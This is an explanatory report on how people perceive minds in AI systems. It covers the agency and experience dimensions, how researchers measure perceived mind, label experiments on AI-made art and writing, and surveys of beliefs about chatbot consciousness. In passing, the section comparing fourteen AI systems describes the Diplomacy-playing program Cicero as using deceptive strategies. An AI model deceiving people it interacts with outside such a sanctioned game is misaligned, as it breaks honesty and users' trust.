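# Mind perception of AI systems and how people evaluate AI-assisted work

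## What does it mean to perceive a mind in an AI system?

Mind perception is the judgment that something has mental capacities, such as thinking, planning, wanting or feeling. People constantly make this judgment about one another, mostly without noticing. They also make it about dogs, unborn children, gods, companies and machines, and, since chatbots came into everyday use, about AI systems. More recently, researchers have begun to ask whether mind perception affects what people think of a poem or picture once they learn that an AI system made it or helped make it.

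A person can perceive a mind in an AI system whether or not it has one. Nobody can observe another mind directly (Gray, Young and Waytz, 2012), and neither self-reports nor measures of brain activity fully settle hard cases such as a fetus, a patient in a persistent vegetative state, or IBM's quiz-playing computer Watson. So people can disagree widely about how much mind an entity has, and some may hold views that the biological evidence contradicts. Institutions sometimes have to decide. *Causes and consequences of mind perception* (Waytz, Gray and colleagues, 2010) describes a US Supreme Court case in which five justices held that corporations have minds they can express, while the other four denied that corporations have thoughts or feelings. It also describes how Standing Bear, a Native American, had to explain to a court in 1879 that he would feel pain if someone pierced his hand.

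People can treat a thing as if it had a mind while believing that it has none. A car that responds predictably seems like a machine, but one that stalls whenever its driver is in a hurry starts to seem wilful. The driver who complains that it has "a mind of its own" still knows that real mental states may need something like a brain, as Theriault and Young (2014) observe of clocks and cars. People seem to have the same mixed view of AI systems. In *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, which concerns chatbots that people use for company, Banks and Li (2026) note that one person may see a mind in an AI system in one situation and deny it in another.

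The claim that people see some mind in chatbots and the claim that chatbots have minds need separate evidence. Researchers can test the first by asking people. If nine out of ten survey respondents said that AI systems feel pain, that would be good evidence of what the respondents believe but very poor evidence that the systems feel pain. To assess the second claim, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, look at how the systems work internally and what they can demonstrably do.

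### Thinking and feeling

People seem to perceive minds along more than one dimension. Since a 2007 survey by Gray, Gray and Wegner, reported in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, most researchers have distinguished two kinds of capacity that people attribute to things. Perceived agency is the attributed capacity to think, plan, remember and control oneself. Perceived experience is the attributed capacity to feel things such as pain, pleasure, hunger, fear and pride. "Experience" here does not mean skill or years of practice, so even a newborn can have plenty of it.

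People rate an ordinary adult high on both agency and experience. They assume that a neighbour can plan a holiday and that it hurts when she stubs her toe. A baby can't plan, but hardly anyone doubts that it feels hunger and fear, so people give it much experience and little agency. They give a robot a fair amount of agency and very little experience. In *Psych Study Defines 'Mind'*, Daniel Wegner, one of the psychologists behind the 2007 survey, described to Li the older view of mind as a single scale, with an adult at the top, then a baby, then a man in a vegetative state, and a dead person at the bottom. A single scale is awkward because a baby and a robot both seem to have less mind than an adult, but the baby mainly lacks agency and the robot mainly lacks experience.

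Recognising emotion in others counts as agency, while having emotions counts as experience. A person can therefore credit a customer-service chatbot with agency for correctly identifying an angry caller without supposing that the caller's shouting upsets it. Freire and colleagues make the general point that crediting a system with competence or agency does not require believing that it feels.

At the end of *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for harm involving AI, participants answered four simple questions, rating the AI systems they use in their own lives from 0 to 100. Two questions covered agency, one on how far such systems can make plans and work towards goals and one on how far they can exercise self-control. The other two covered experience, one on pain and one on pleasure. Some psychologists argue for three dimensions instead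 of two, but most work on AI uses this division into thinking and feeling.

### How anthropomorphism differs

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics to something that is not human. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) includes humanlike motivations, intentions and emotions among those characteristics, so the concept overlaps heavily with mind perception. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, though the concepts differ in a few ways that matter later in this report.

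- Mind perception applies to humans as well. Someone who wonders whether a patient in a coma can feel pain is engaged in mind perception, and there is nothing anthropomorphic about it.
- Anthropomorphism can concern the body alone. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* separates a physical form, which depends on how human a thing looks, from a mental form, which depends on attributing a mind to it. A shop mannequin looks very human and nobody thinks it is planning anything.
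- A mental capacity need not be a specifically human one. A dog owner who thinks the dog is hungry has attributed experience to the dog without making it any more like a person.

People also confuse what designers do with what users conclude. A company can give its AI system a name, a voice and a habit of saying "I", but only users' answers can show whether they think the system has thoughts or feelings. If a researcher gives an AI a friendly name to make it seem more like it has a mind, they have to check whether the name had that effect.

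Language probably does more than names or faces to make people perceive a mind in an AI system. For most of history, open-ended and meaningful language came almost exclusively from people. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that people therefore plausibly use a shortcut and assume there is a mind behind fluent, responsive words. Freire and colleagues trace this tendency back to ELIZA, an early and very simple chatbot whose users read understanding into its replies. They suspect that knowing one is talking to a computer may not be enough to stop people from doing this. Poems and stories are a special case because readers usually can't see the maker, so they have to infer what the maker is like from the words themselves or the name printed above them.

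### Why a maker's mind might matter

An event means more to people when they think someone intended it. Waytz and colleagues give the example of a falling tree branch, which is far more noteworthy if a person dropped it than if the wind blew it down. They also cite an experiment in which an electric shock hurt more when the recipient thought someone had delivered it on purpose.

Art and writing look like an extreme case because people usually take them to express what somebody meant or felt. Messingschlager and Appel (2023), in *Mind ascribed to AI and the appreciation of AI-generated art*, describe how each half of a perceived mind, agency and experience, could contribute. A maker needs agency to form a coherent idea for a work, choose styles and techniques, and carry out the idea on purpose. It needs experience to have feelings that the work could express and a viewer could pick up. A maker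 with neither would seem to have nothing to express, even if the work were attractive.

PsyPost's *People ascribe intentions and emotions to both human- and AI-made art* (2023) describes a study in which viewers judged whether the maker of each artwork had intended to convey emotion. They answered no in 43% of cases, most often for AI-made works that carried an AI label. As the headline suggests, some viewers did credit AI-made works with an emotional purpose, so the AI label does not rule out such a judgment.

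Older research on forgery suggests, but does not show, that people would object to art made by something without a mind. Behavioral Scientist's *When Robots Paint* describes an experiment in which participants saw a copy of an artwork and were told that the copyist was the original artist, the artist's assistant or a forger. They rated the assistant's copy lower than the artist's own, even though the two were indistinguishable, both bore the artist's signature and both would have sold for the same price. The psychologist Ellen Winner's explanation is that people feel they are reading "the traces of the artist's mind" in a work. But an assistant thinks and feels as much as an artist does, so the participants were missing one particular person's mind, and the experiment doesn't show that they would object in the same way to a maker with no mind at all.

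The idea that a maker's mind matters is therefore best treated as a hypothesis. It combines three claims:

- People who believe that an AI system made a work see less agency and less experience in its maker than people who believe that a person made it.
- People who see less mind in the maker appreciate the work less.
- The lower appreciation comes about because of the lower perceived mind.

Any of these could be false while the others hold. People might see hardly any mind in an AI system and not care. We can enjoy the shape of a seashell without imagining a maker, and *AI-aesthetics and the artificial author* (Arielli, 2023) argues that although we often look for a human mind behind a work, we can still value works that have none. Or people might care about who made a work for some other reason. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) lists two rival explanations from earlier research: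 the effort that goes into a work and its authentic connection to a maker. Either would lower ratings of AI work, and a reader could care about either without having any view on whether machines can feel.

### Work by AI and work with AI

AI-generated work is presented as produced by an AI system, while AI-assisted work is presented as made by a person who used an AI system for part of it. If someone types "write a poem about grief," publishes the first result and says so, the poem is AI-generated. If they write the poem themselves, ask a chatbot for a better rhyme in the last verse and say so, it is AI-assisted. Many cases fall between these two. Both definitions depend on what the audience is told, which may differ from what actually happened.

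The hypothesis gives a fairly clear prediction for AI-generated work but a less clear one for AI-assisted work, because readers could see either the person or the AI system as the mind behind it. If readers only need someone with feelings and intentions to be involved, AI-assisted work should lose little, since the person is. If they think the AI system supplied the expressive part and the person merely approved it, the loss could be nearly as large as for work by AI alone.

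### Quality, appreciation and credit

"People rate AI work lower" could mean at least three things. Suppose a wedding guest finds the best man's speech well constructed and moving, then learns that a chatbot wrote most of it. She may still think the speech was well constructed, which is a judgment of its quality. She may feel less moved in retrospect, which is a change in her appreciation. And she will probably give the best man less credit, meaning a smaller share of the authorship and the praise (in other settings, of the ownership or the money).

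Messingschlager and Appel define appreciation as covering more than quality, including finding a work meaningful or beautiful, feeling moved or touched by it, and enjoying looking at it. The hypothesis about the maker's mind fits appreciation most naturally, since a reader who thinks a poem's maker has no mind has little reason to think its metre is worse. Credit may work differently. Waytz and colleagues connect perceived agency with responsibility, so one might expect praise to go to whoever seems to have done the planning, even if nobody thinks that party can feel anything.

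### The label experiment

Researchers usually study these questions with a label experiment, in which people judge the same work but get different information about who made it.

Suppose a researcher asks 400 people to read the same short poem and rate how moving it is on a scale from 1 to 7. The researcher randomly shows each reader one of two bylines, "by Ruth Calder, poet" or "by an AI system". If the average rating is 5.0 with the human byline and 4.7 with the AI byline, the difference of 0.3 points, or 6%, is the AI discount, the fall in a work's rating caused by telling people that AI made it or helped to make it. These numbers are invented, but they are not far from real ones. The University of Michigan's business school reported an average drop of 6.2% across a series of experiments on writing.

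The design rules out most other explanations for the gap. Both groups read the same text, so the wording cannot be the cause. Readers were assigned a byline at random, so with enough readers the groups should be about equally fond of poetry and equally suspicious of AI. That leaves the byline or chance, and statistical tests estimate the role of chance. Chen and colleagues write that such studies "hold the work fixed and manipulate the belief".

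The experiment cannot show whether AI systems write good poems, because it uses only one poem and does not compare works by their true origin. Messingschlager and Appel, for example, showed all their participants AI-generated pictures and told some of them that a fictional human artist had made the picture. An experiment with only two groups also cannot show whether the AI byline lowered ratings or the poet's name raised them. Chen and colleagues describe the same gap as a "human premium" rather than a penalty for AI. Adding a third group with no byline helps somewhat, although those readers will form their own guesses about the author. People usually have to guess outside the laboratory too, where pictures and poems rarely come with a trustworthy label, and a label experiment does not show how they do so.

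The most serious limit for the hypothesis about the maker's mind is that a byline changes several beliefs at once. "By an AI system" may suggest that the maker feels nothing, but it may equally suggest that the poem took four seconds to produce. Researchers therefore often ask readers how much agency and experience the maker has, then run a mediation analysis, a statistical test of whether the data are consistent with the byline affecting ratings through perceived mind. This helps only up to a point, because researchers assign the bylines at random but not readers' views of the maker's mind. A reader who loved the harbour poem might for that reason credit its maker with deeper feelings, and the data would look much the same as if the perceived feelings had raised the rating. A more direct test keeps the AI byline and changes how much of a mind the AI system seems to have, for instance by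 describing it as able to feel, then checks whether the ratings go up.

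## How do researchers measure the mind people perceive?

To test whether a maker's mind matters, researchers need to measure how much mind each person sees in the maker. They nearly always use a questionnaire, and many of the questionnaires in use derive from a web survey that Gray and colleagues published in 2007. The choices Gray and colleagues made about whom to compare and what to ask still affect what later studies can find.

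### The 2007 survey

Gray and colleagues had people compare 13 characters. Seven were living humans: a seven-week-old fetus, a five-month-old baby, a five-year-old girl, a woman, a man, a man in a persistent vegetative state, and the respondent. The others were a frog, a family dog, a wild chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a robot called Kismet. Respondents read that Kismet picked up social signals from people and replied with its gaze, face, posture and "vocal babbles". The best-known result on robots is therefore based on a machine that could not talk, which makes it a poor stand-in for a chatbot.

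Each respondent picked a survey about one mental capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans. They saw the characters two at a time, in all 78 possible pairs, and marked on a five-point scale which of the two had more of that capacity. Someone who had picked pain might compare the frog with Kismet, then the baby with God. There were 18 surveys on capacities and six on personal judgments, such as which character the respondent liked more. In all, 2,040 people completed 2,399 surveys. Most of them were female, white and Christian, and their average age was 30.

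Gray and colleagues averaged the answers to give each character a score on each capacity, then ran a factor analysis, which tests whether a few scores can summarize many measurements. For example, if pupils who do well in algebra also do well in geometry and physics, a single score for mathematical ability can summarize all three marks. If their French and history marks rise and fall together but have little to do with the other three, a second score is needed. In the survey, the characters took the place of the pupils and the capacities took the place of the subjects. Two scores accounted for 97% of the variation in all 18 capacities.

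A capacity's "loading" on a score shows how closely the two go together, with 1 meaning perfectly and 0 meaning not at all. These are some of the loadings that Gray and colleagues reported:

| Capacity | Experience | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Hunger | .97 | .15 |
| Pain | .89 | .41 |
| Pride | .71 | .69 |
| Consciousness | .71 | .69 |
| Thought | .68 | .73 |
| Planning | .55 | .82 |
| Self-control | .18 | .97 |

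The analysis produces scores without names, so Gray and colleagues called the one that went with hunger, fear and pain "experience" and the one that went with self-control, morality and memory "agency." They assigned 11 capacities to experience and seven to agency. Some assignments were clear, but others were close. Pride and consciousness count as experience by a margin of 0.02.

According to the summary in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (Ladak, Wilks and colleagues, 2025), Kismet's agency fell between the chimpanzee's and the five-year-old girl's, and its experience was about level with the dead woman's. God ranked high on agency and low on experience. These positions are relative because respondents only said which of two characters had more of a given capacity. They could rank Kismet's agency above a chimpanzee's without thinking that Kismet had much of it.

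The division between agency and experience might matter because the two were linked to different moral judgments. One survey asked which character would deserve more punishment if both had caused a death. The answers correlated with agency at .82 and with experience at .22 (a correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). Another survey asked which character it would be more painful to harm, and those answers correlated with experience at .85 and with agency at .26. Gray and colleagues concluded that people link agency to responsibility and experience to rights. Liking a character, wanting to save it and thinking that it had a soul correlated with both. All of these correlations are based on 13 characters, so one or two unusual cases, such as God, could change them a lot.

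### How many dimensions are there?

Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, objected that the survey never led respondents to think about how different capacities relate. Some people ranked the characters by their capacity for joy and others by their capacity for pain. The two rankings could match without anyone thinking that joy and pain are closely related. Similarly, ranking animals by weight and by lifespan gives similar lists, with elephants near the top and mice near the bottom, though nobody thinks weight and lifespan are the same thing.

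Weisman and colleagues turned the design around. Each participant rated one character on 40 capacities, from 0 (not at all capable) to 6 (highly capable). In their first two studies, with about 400 people each, the character was either a beetle or a robot. They chose these two because people disagree about them, and the disagreements show which capacities people tend to grant or deny together. Three groups emerged:

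- Body: getting hungry, feeling pain, feeling tired and feeling fear, along with having free will.
- Heart: embarrassment, pride and guilt, but also telling right from wrong and exercising self-restraint.
- Mind: remembering, seeing, detecting sounds, communicating and working toward a goal.

Each of the three groups includes both experience and agency. Self-control, which had the highest agency loading in 2007, is in the same group as pride. The same three groups appeared when 431 people rated 21 things ranging from a stapler to an adult human. The ratings of robots also complicate the usual summary that people see some agency in machines and almost no experience. Participants readily agreed that robots can see things and sense temperatures, which are experiences of a sort, but denied that robots can tell right from wrong, which Gray and colleagues had counted as agency.

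Weisman and colleagues also repeated the 2007 survey with 248 new people and found agency and experience again, both with the original questions and when they ran the same paired comparisons with their own 40 capacities. So the 2007 result is solid, but it seems to depend on asking people to compare characters. Weisman and colleagues suggest that agency and experience may describe how people sort beings, while body, heart and mind describe how people divide up mental life.

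Malle (2019), in *How Many Dimensions of Mind Perception Really Are There?*, objected that agency in the 2007 survey combined different kinds of capacities. Planning and self-control are clearly about acting, but memory and recognising emotions are less so. Using longer and reworded lists of capacities, Malle mostly found three groups, which were affect (such as pain, hunger and joy), moral and mental regulation (such as having values and setting goals) and what Malle called reality interaction (such as perceiving, learning and communicating). When participants said which capacities they would like a home or military robot to have, rather than which it has, the capacities fell into five groups.

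Tzelios, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Evidence of the unidimensional structure of mind perception*, found only one dimension. Each participant rated at least 40 things, including a chair, a whale and the United Nations, on every capacity in the study. In all four studies, a single scale from no mind to a highly developed mind accounted for 80% to 85% of the variation. When Tzelios and colleagues forced an earlier version of the data into two dimensions, the two roughly resembled agency and experience, but the fit was poor. Each study had only 37 to 156 psychology students, and the four studies covered only 11 capacities between them. Tzelios and colleagues accept that a longer list might have changed the result.

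The dimensions people perceive may also vary by culture. In *The Minds of God(s) and Humans*, Willard and McNamara (2019) found agency and experience in two North American samples, but in Fijian samples they found a third dimension related to social relationships.

I think these results conflict less than they appear to, and there may be no single right number of dimensions, because a factor analysis can only summarise the differences that a study contains. If participants rate both rocks and adult humans, the gap between having a mind and having none is much larger than any other difference, and one scale captures most of the variation. The 2007 data already came close to a single scale, with the experience factor accounting for 88% of the variation and agency for only 8%. If participants rate only a robot, that gap disappears and the differences between kinds of capacity become easier to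 see.

Work on AI systems doesn't settle how many dimensions perceived mind has either. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports three, yet in one of its experiments, ratings of mind and ratings of sentience correlated at .89. Most research on AI still uses two dimensions, agency and experience. This division is a convention, but it makes studies easier to compare, and each dimension gives a different reason why a maker's mind might matter.

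### Shorter and simpler questionnaires

Few people would answer 18 questions about each of a dozen machines, so Ladak and colleagues cut the list to four, on planning, self-control, pain and pleasure. They tested these on 975 US adults, each of whom rated 13 things from a pool of 26 that included 14 AI systems. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* used the same four questions with its mock jurors.

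The short scale performed fairly well. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely answers to a set of questions vary together, was .83 for agency and .97 for experience, where 1 is the maximum. Ladak and colleagues also asked two pairs of moral questions, one about whether each thing can do wrong and the other about whether people can wrong it. Four separate scores fit the answers better than one or two did, which supports scoring agency and experience separately.

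A high alpha shows that people give similar answers to the pain and pleasure questions, but not what they mean by those answers. The short scale also leaves out memory, communication, thought and recognising emotions, which the 2007 list included under agency. These are the abilities a chatbot shows most clearly, so the four-question scale may well give it a lower agency score than the 18 questions would.

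"Agency" can also mean different things in different questionnaires. *Physical embodiment and anthropomorphism of AI tutors* uses a scale that measures agency by how intelligent, rational, intentional and conscious a robot seems. In the 2007 survey, consciousness fell under experience, though only narrowly. *The human-robot interaction scale database* lists separate instruments based on the 2007 dimensions, on the scheme of Weisman and colleagues, and on a single dimension. Two papers can therefore both report "perceived agency" or "perceived mind" while measuring different things.

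Some researchers want only one overall score. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) and *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), two studies of how people respond to chatbots, both use seven statements about whether the chatbot has a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness, desires, beliefs and emotions. Participants rate each statement from 1 to 7, and the researchers can then average the ratings. However, someone who is sure that a chatbot has intentions and equally sure that it has no feelings can end up with the same middling score as someone who half believes all seven statements, so the average can't show whether thinking or feeling mattered to a reader.

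Survey respondents may also understand a word differently from the researchers who use it. Weisman and colleagues found that "holding beliefs" grouped with guilt and pride, and "having free will" with hunger and pain. They suspect that many people take "beliefs" to mean moral convictions and "free will" to mean the ability to move on one's own. A psychologist who asks whether a chatbot holds beliefs, meaning whether it represents facts about the world, may get answers about whether it has principles.

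Single questions are even easier to ask, but the answers then depend on how respondents understand one word. Some researchers add a definition. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), which put its questions to language models instead of people, asks how far chatbots have "intentions (preferences and plans)". The definition in parentheses would probably help human respondents too, but the study's definition of sentience, "the capacity for valenced phenomenal experiences such as pleasure and pain", might not.

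### People who see minds everywhere

Some people see minds in many kinds of things, so a high rating for an AI system may reflect the person more than the system. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* separates measures of this general tendency from measures of how someone sees a particular robot. The best-known measure of the tendency is the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, which has 30 items on technology, animals and nature. The Anthropomorphic Tendencies Scale has 78 items.

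Questions in this style ask for a rating from 0 to 10 of how far the average robot has consciousness, a cheetah experiences emotions and the ocean has consciousness. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) lists these three as questions for language models. An answer about a cheetah is more useful as a control than as a measure of the mind someone sees in an AI artist. If two readers both give an AI poet 4 out of 7 for having feelings, but only one thinks the ocean is conscious, their ratings probably mean different things. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* describes a shorter version with only the items on technology. That version saves time, but it makes the control harder to separate from what researchers are trying to explain.

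### Measures that don't ask

People may also treat something as having a mind without saying so, or without noticing. Researchers try to infer this from behaviour, using implicit measures. One is based on the Sally-Anne test from child psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief expects her to look for the marble in the basket. Researchers can put a robot in Sally's place, and an adult who expects the robot to look in the basket seems to treat it as having a belief.

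Banks and Li, summarising this research, report that most implicit measures for AI with a body do not match what people say when asked directly whether the machine has a mind. In one study, only the implicit measures that concerned feelings matched people's direct answers.

The implicit tests may be too easy to pass. A driver whose satnav has an old map expects it to direct her down a road that closed last year. She has predicted its behaviour from outdated information, as in the Sally-Anne test, but she doesn't think the satnav has a mind. So when the two kinds of measure disagree, the explicit one isn't necessarily wrong.

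### Can people separate agency from experience in an AI artist?

Messingschlager and Appel used the full 2007 list in their two art experiments. They turned the 18 capacities into statements about the artist, and participants rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale. The items within each half had high internal consistency, with alphas between .84 and .98.

Unfortunately, ratings of agency and experience were also correlated, at .65 among the 176 German participants in the first experiment and .89 among the 381 US participants in the second. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the two ratings have in common, about 42% and 79%. In the second experiment, how much agency someone saw in the artist predicted how much experience they saw quite well.

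The study design could explain a little of the overlap. These figures pool people who read about a human artist with people who read about an AI one, and the AI label lowered both ratings, which would make them correlate even if they were otherwise unrelated. Controlling for the label, using the correlations that Messingschlager and Appel report, still leaves a correlation of about .69 in the first experiment and .84 in the second.

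The list of capacities is a more likely cause of the .89 correlation. *Feeling robots and human zombies*, a later paper by Gray and Wegner, describes agency and experience as independent dimensions. But the 2007 survey used a kind of factor analysis that always produces uncorrelated scores, so its results don't show that plain averages of the items in each group would also be uncorrelated. Many of the items load on both scores, and the 2007 loadings imply that averages of the 11 experience items and the seven agency items would correlate at about .9 across the 13 characters. That correlation is across characters, not people, but it suggests that the .89 is not peculiar to the second experiment.

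Participants still distinguished agency from experience to some extent. The AI label lowered agency by about half a point and experience by about 1.6 points in the first experiment, and by 1.3 and 1.9 points in the second. So these ratings can show that an AI label affects one half of perceived mind more than the other. They are much worse at showing which half matters for appreciation, because a statistical model can't reliably separate the effects of two predictors that nearly duplicate each other. Messingschlager and Appel analysed agency and experience in separate models. That avoids the unstable estimates, but an effect attributed to experience may really be due to agency, or to a general impression of the artist that influences both ratings.

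### What does a rating of "pride" mean?

Pride was on the 2007 list, so these participants had to rate the pride of an artist that, for many of them, was an AI system. The questionnaire doesn't distinguish between the reasons a participant might pick 3 out of 5. She may believe that the system can feel a little pride, she may be speaking figuratively, she may be going along with a researcher who has just introduced the system as an artist, or she may not know and have picked the middle.

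People may interpret questions about feelings loosely, as they seem to when researchers ask about things that almost nobody thinks have feelings. *The Impact of Anthropomorphic Eco-Friendly Logos on Consumers' Green Purchase Intention* had people rate a logo on the statement "It has the capacity to love". Anyone who gave the logo more than the minimum rating presumably meant that it looked friendly or caring.

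Takahashi, Ban and Asada (2016), in *Semantic Differential Scale Method Can Reveal Multi-Dimensional Aspects of Mind Perception*, worry that direct questions about a target's mental capacities can miss people's impressions of it. Someone who meets a humanlike android may get a strong impression that it is hungry while knowing that it can't be. If asked whether it can feel hunger, they will answer from what they know. The researchers therefore gave 500 Japanese adults 21 pairs of opposite adjectives, such as cold and warm or irrational and rational, and had them rate seven targets on a scale between each pair. The targets included a robot, a supercomputer and an adult friend. The two main scores, which the researchers named emotion and intelligence, correlated at .80 and .75 with experience and agency scores, respectively, from the 2007 questions.

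In this Japanese sample, the robot and the supercomputer scored above the adult human on agency, so the 2007 ranking of machines may not hold across populations. Adjective ratings capture an impression without showing whether the person believes it. Someone can call a satnav's voice warm, for example, without believing that the satnav has feelings.

To tell belief from a loose way of speaking, researchers could check whether people's ratings predict the behavior that belief should produce. For example, a person who really thinks an AI system can suffer should be at least a little reluctant to insult it for fun. The distinction matters for the art studies because a viewer who calls the maker proud and sensitive may only be praising the picture.

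## How much mind do people see in AI systems, and what changes their view?

People see some mind in AI systems, mostly agency and very little experience. This pattern has held since the 2007 survey, but how much mind they see depends a good deal on which system they judge, what researchers ask, and what participants have just read or seen.

### Fourteen AI systems compared

Ladak and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using their four-question scale. The 14 AI systems included chatbots, voice assistants, a robot vacuum cleaner and a self-driving Tesla. The 12 other things included a plate, a river, an ant, a corporation and an adult human. Participants saw a picture and a two-sentence description of each thing, then rated it from 0 to 100.

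| | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-rated thing | 4.01 (rock) | 3.64 (plate) |
| Lowest-rated AI system | 21.85 (Jennie, a robotic puppy) | 4.86 (Roomba, a vacuum cleaner) |
| Highest-rated AI system | 39.42 (Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy) | 16.87 (Jennie) |
| Adult human | 93.72 | 96.93 |

Even the highest-rated AI system scored about 54 points below an adult human on agency and 80 points below on experience. Cicero was rated about as high as a human toddler on agency, but this is less impressive than it sounds because half of that score is about self-control. All 14 systems scored below an ant.

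Jennie, which is designed to comfort people, ranked last among the AI systems on agency and first on experience. This suggests that people don't place everything on a single scale of mind. Even so, participants rated its capacity to feel far below an ant's and slightly below a corporation's.

The chatbots ranked in the middle of the AI systems on agency. On experience, ChatGPT was statistically indistinguishable from a rock and a hard drive, and Replika, a chatbot that people use for company, scored a little higher. DALL-E, the only image generator on the list and so the most relevant to questions about art, scored lower on agency than Cicero or the Tesla and no higher on experience than ChatGPT. If people bring these views to a picture with an AI label, they start out seeing very little mind behind it.

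The ranking of the AI systems should be treated with some caution, because the descriptions participants read partly answered the questions. Participants read that Cicero could negotiate and use deceptive strategies, and that AgentGPT, a program that carries out tasks by itself, could achieve complex goals by breaking instructions into subtasks. They then rated how far each could "make plans and work towards goals". The description of ChatGPT mentioned only conversing, answering questions and providing information, and ChatGPT scored lower than both. Many participants knew little about several of the systems, so they had little else to base their ratings on.

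Perceived agency was also a poor guide to which AI systems people hold responsible. The Tesla scored 54.58 on moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong, level with a chimpanzee. Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, had the most perceived agency of any AI system but scored above only the Roomba and a chess program on moral agency. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people may be thinking about how much harm each system could do, since a car, unlike a Diplomacy program, can kill someone.

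### Chatbots score higher on a longer list

Chatbots score much higher for thinking on questionnaires that ask about more abilities. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) had 410 US adults rate ChatGPT on 20 mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100, in July and August 2024. Ten concerned what the researchers call intelligence, which is close to agency but also includes memory, communication, knowledge and reasoning. The other ten concerned experience, such as fear, guilt and happiness. ChatGPT averaged 59.39 for intelligence and 12.25 for experience.

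The intelligence score is about 20 points above the highest agency score of any AI system in the 14-system comparison, while the experience score is well within that comparison's range. So the choice of questions seems to matter a lot for how much thinking people see in a chatbot and hardly at all for how much feeling they see. A conference poster, *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), supports this. Its 529 participants rated ChatGPT above infants, animals and robots on thinking, though not above adults, and below everything except robots on experience. Depending on the questionnaire, people rate ChatGPT above a chimpanzee on thinking or below an ant on agency, but either way they don't think it feels much.

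The intelligence ratings probably reflect real beliefs, because they predicted what people did. Colombatto and colleagues also asked their participants 40 questions such as "Which country has a larger population: Colombia or Germany?" After answering, participants saw advice that they believed came from ChatGPT but that actually came from earlier participants, and they could then change their answers. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took the advice more often, while those who credited it with more experience took it slightly less often. The second result doesn't tell us whether the experience ratings reflect real beliefs, because someone can think that a chatbot suffers and still not trust its factual answers.

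### How many people think a chatbot is conscious?

Surveys have found that between a tenth and two thirds of people attribute sentience or some consciousness to ChatGPT. In a 2024 paper by Colombatto and Fleming, 67% of 300 respondents attributed some consciousness to it, according to TrendWatching. Ladak and colleagues cite a nationally representative US survey in which 10% believed that ChatGPT is sentient and 20% believed that at least some existing AI system is.

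Most of the difference probably comes from how researchers count. Colombatto and Fleming asked people to rate ChatGPT from 1 (clearly not conscious) to 100 (clearly conscious), and their 67% includes everyone who answered above 1. That includes people who picked 3, who were almost certain that ChatGPT isn't conscious. When Colombatto and colleagues used the same scale in 2024, 57% of people answered above 1, but the median was 6, and a minority of high ratings raised the average to 21.51.

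The nationally representative survey asked people whether they believed ChatGPT was sentient, which it defined as having positive and negative experiences, so it counted only those willing to say they held that belief. Both results can be true because most Americans won't completely rule out that a chatbot is conscious, but few think it is.

### Telling people that an AI can think or feel

People's perception of mind in an AI system changes most when they are told that it has one. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* describes four experiments in which 2,702 US adults read about Corion, a fictional office assistant that does calculations and looks up information.

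In the first experiment, 254 people read one of two descriptions of Corion. In one, an autonomous Corion could turn itself on, and when a cool breeze came through the room, it stopped its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the other, Corion could never turn itself on or act independently. People who read about the autonomous Corion rated its overall mind about 28 points higher on a 100-point scale. The effect size was d = 1.47, where d is the gap between the two groups divided by the typical spread of answers. Researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large.

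The second experiment, with 256 people, did the same for sentience. One group read that Corion felt intense pleasure in the breeze and stayed content long afterwards, and the other read that it felt nothing. The gap in perceived mind between the groups was about 45 points (d = 2.14).

People also inferred capacities they hadn't been told about. Those who read only that Corion had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher than those who read that it had no feelings, and those who read only that it was autonomous rated its sentience about 30 points higher than those who read that it wasn't. To limit these inferences, the last two experiments, with 741 and 1,451 people, told everyone whether Corion had each capacity. The description of one capacity then explained 5% or less of the variation in ratings of the other. Sentience still affected ratings of overall mind much more than autonomy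 did, accounting for 61% and 49% of the variation in the two experiments, against 14% and 11% for autonomy.

These numbers overstate how much a description could change people's view of a real system. Corion is fictional, so readers may accept that it enjoys a breeze only in the way they accept that a character in a novel is jealous. Also, no group read a neutral description, so each effect is the difference between readers told that Corion has a capacity and readers told that it doesn't.

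The size of the distortion probably differs between sentience and autonomy. People who read that Corion felt nothing gave it 6.45 out of 100 for sentience, roughly what people give real AI systems for experience. The denial therefore seems to have barely changed what they already assumed, and most of the effect came from claiming that Corion feels. People who read that Corion lacked autonomy gave it 11.58 for autonomy, well below the agency that people see in real systems, so some of the autonomy effect probably comes from lowering ratings. This comparison is rough because the questions differed across the studies.

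A description changed people's views much less when they talked to a real chatbot. Banks and Li recruited 46 passers-by at places such as fairs, shops and a museum to chat for 15 minutes with Jackie, a companion made in Replika. Before the chat, half read that Jackie offered social connection "based on their deep mind and emotion", and half read that it simulated this without any mind or emotion. Participants rated how much mind they saw in AI before the chat and in Jackie afterwards, on a scale from 1 to 7. Perceived experience rose by 0.11 points in the first group and fell by 0.22 in the second (d = 0.43). Perceived agency rose in both, by 0.52 and 0.22 points (d = 0.25).

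Neither difference was statistically significant, and 46 people are too few to detect effects of this size reliably. Even if the measured shift in experience is accurate, it is about 5% of the length of the scale. On a 100-point scale, that would be five or six points, compared with the 80 points between Jennie and an adult human.

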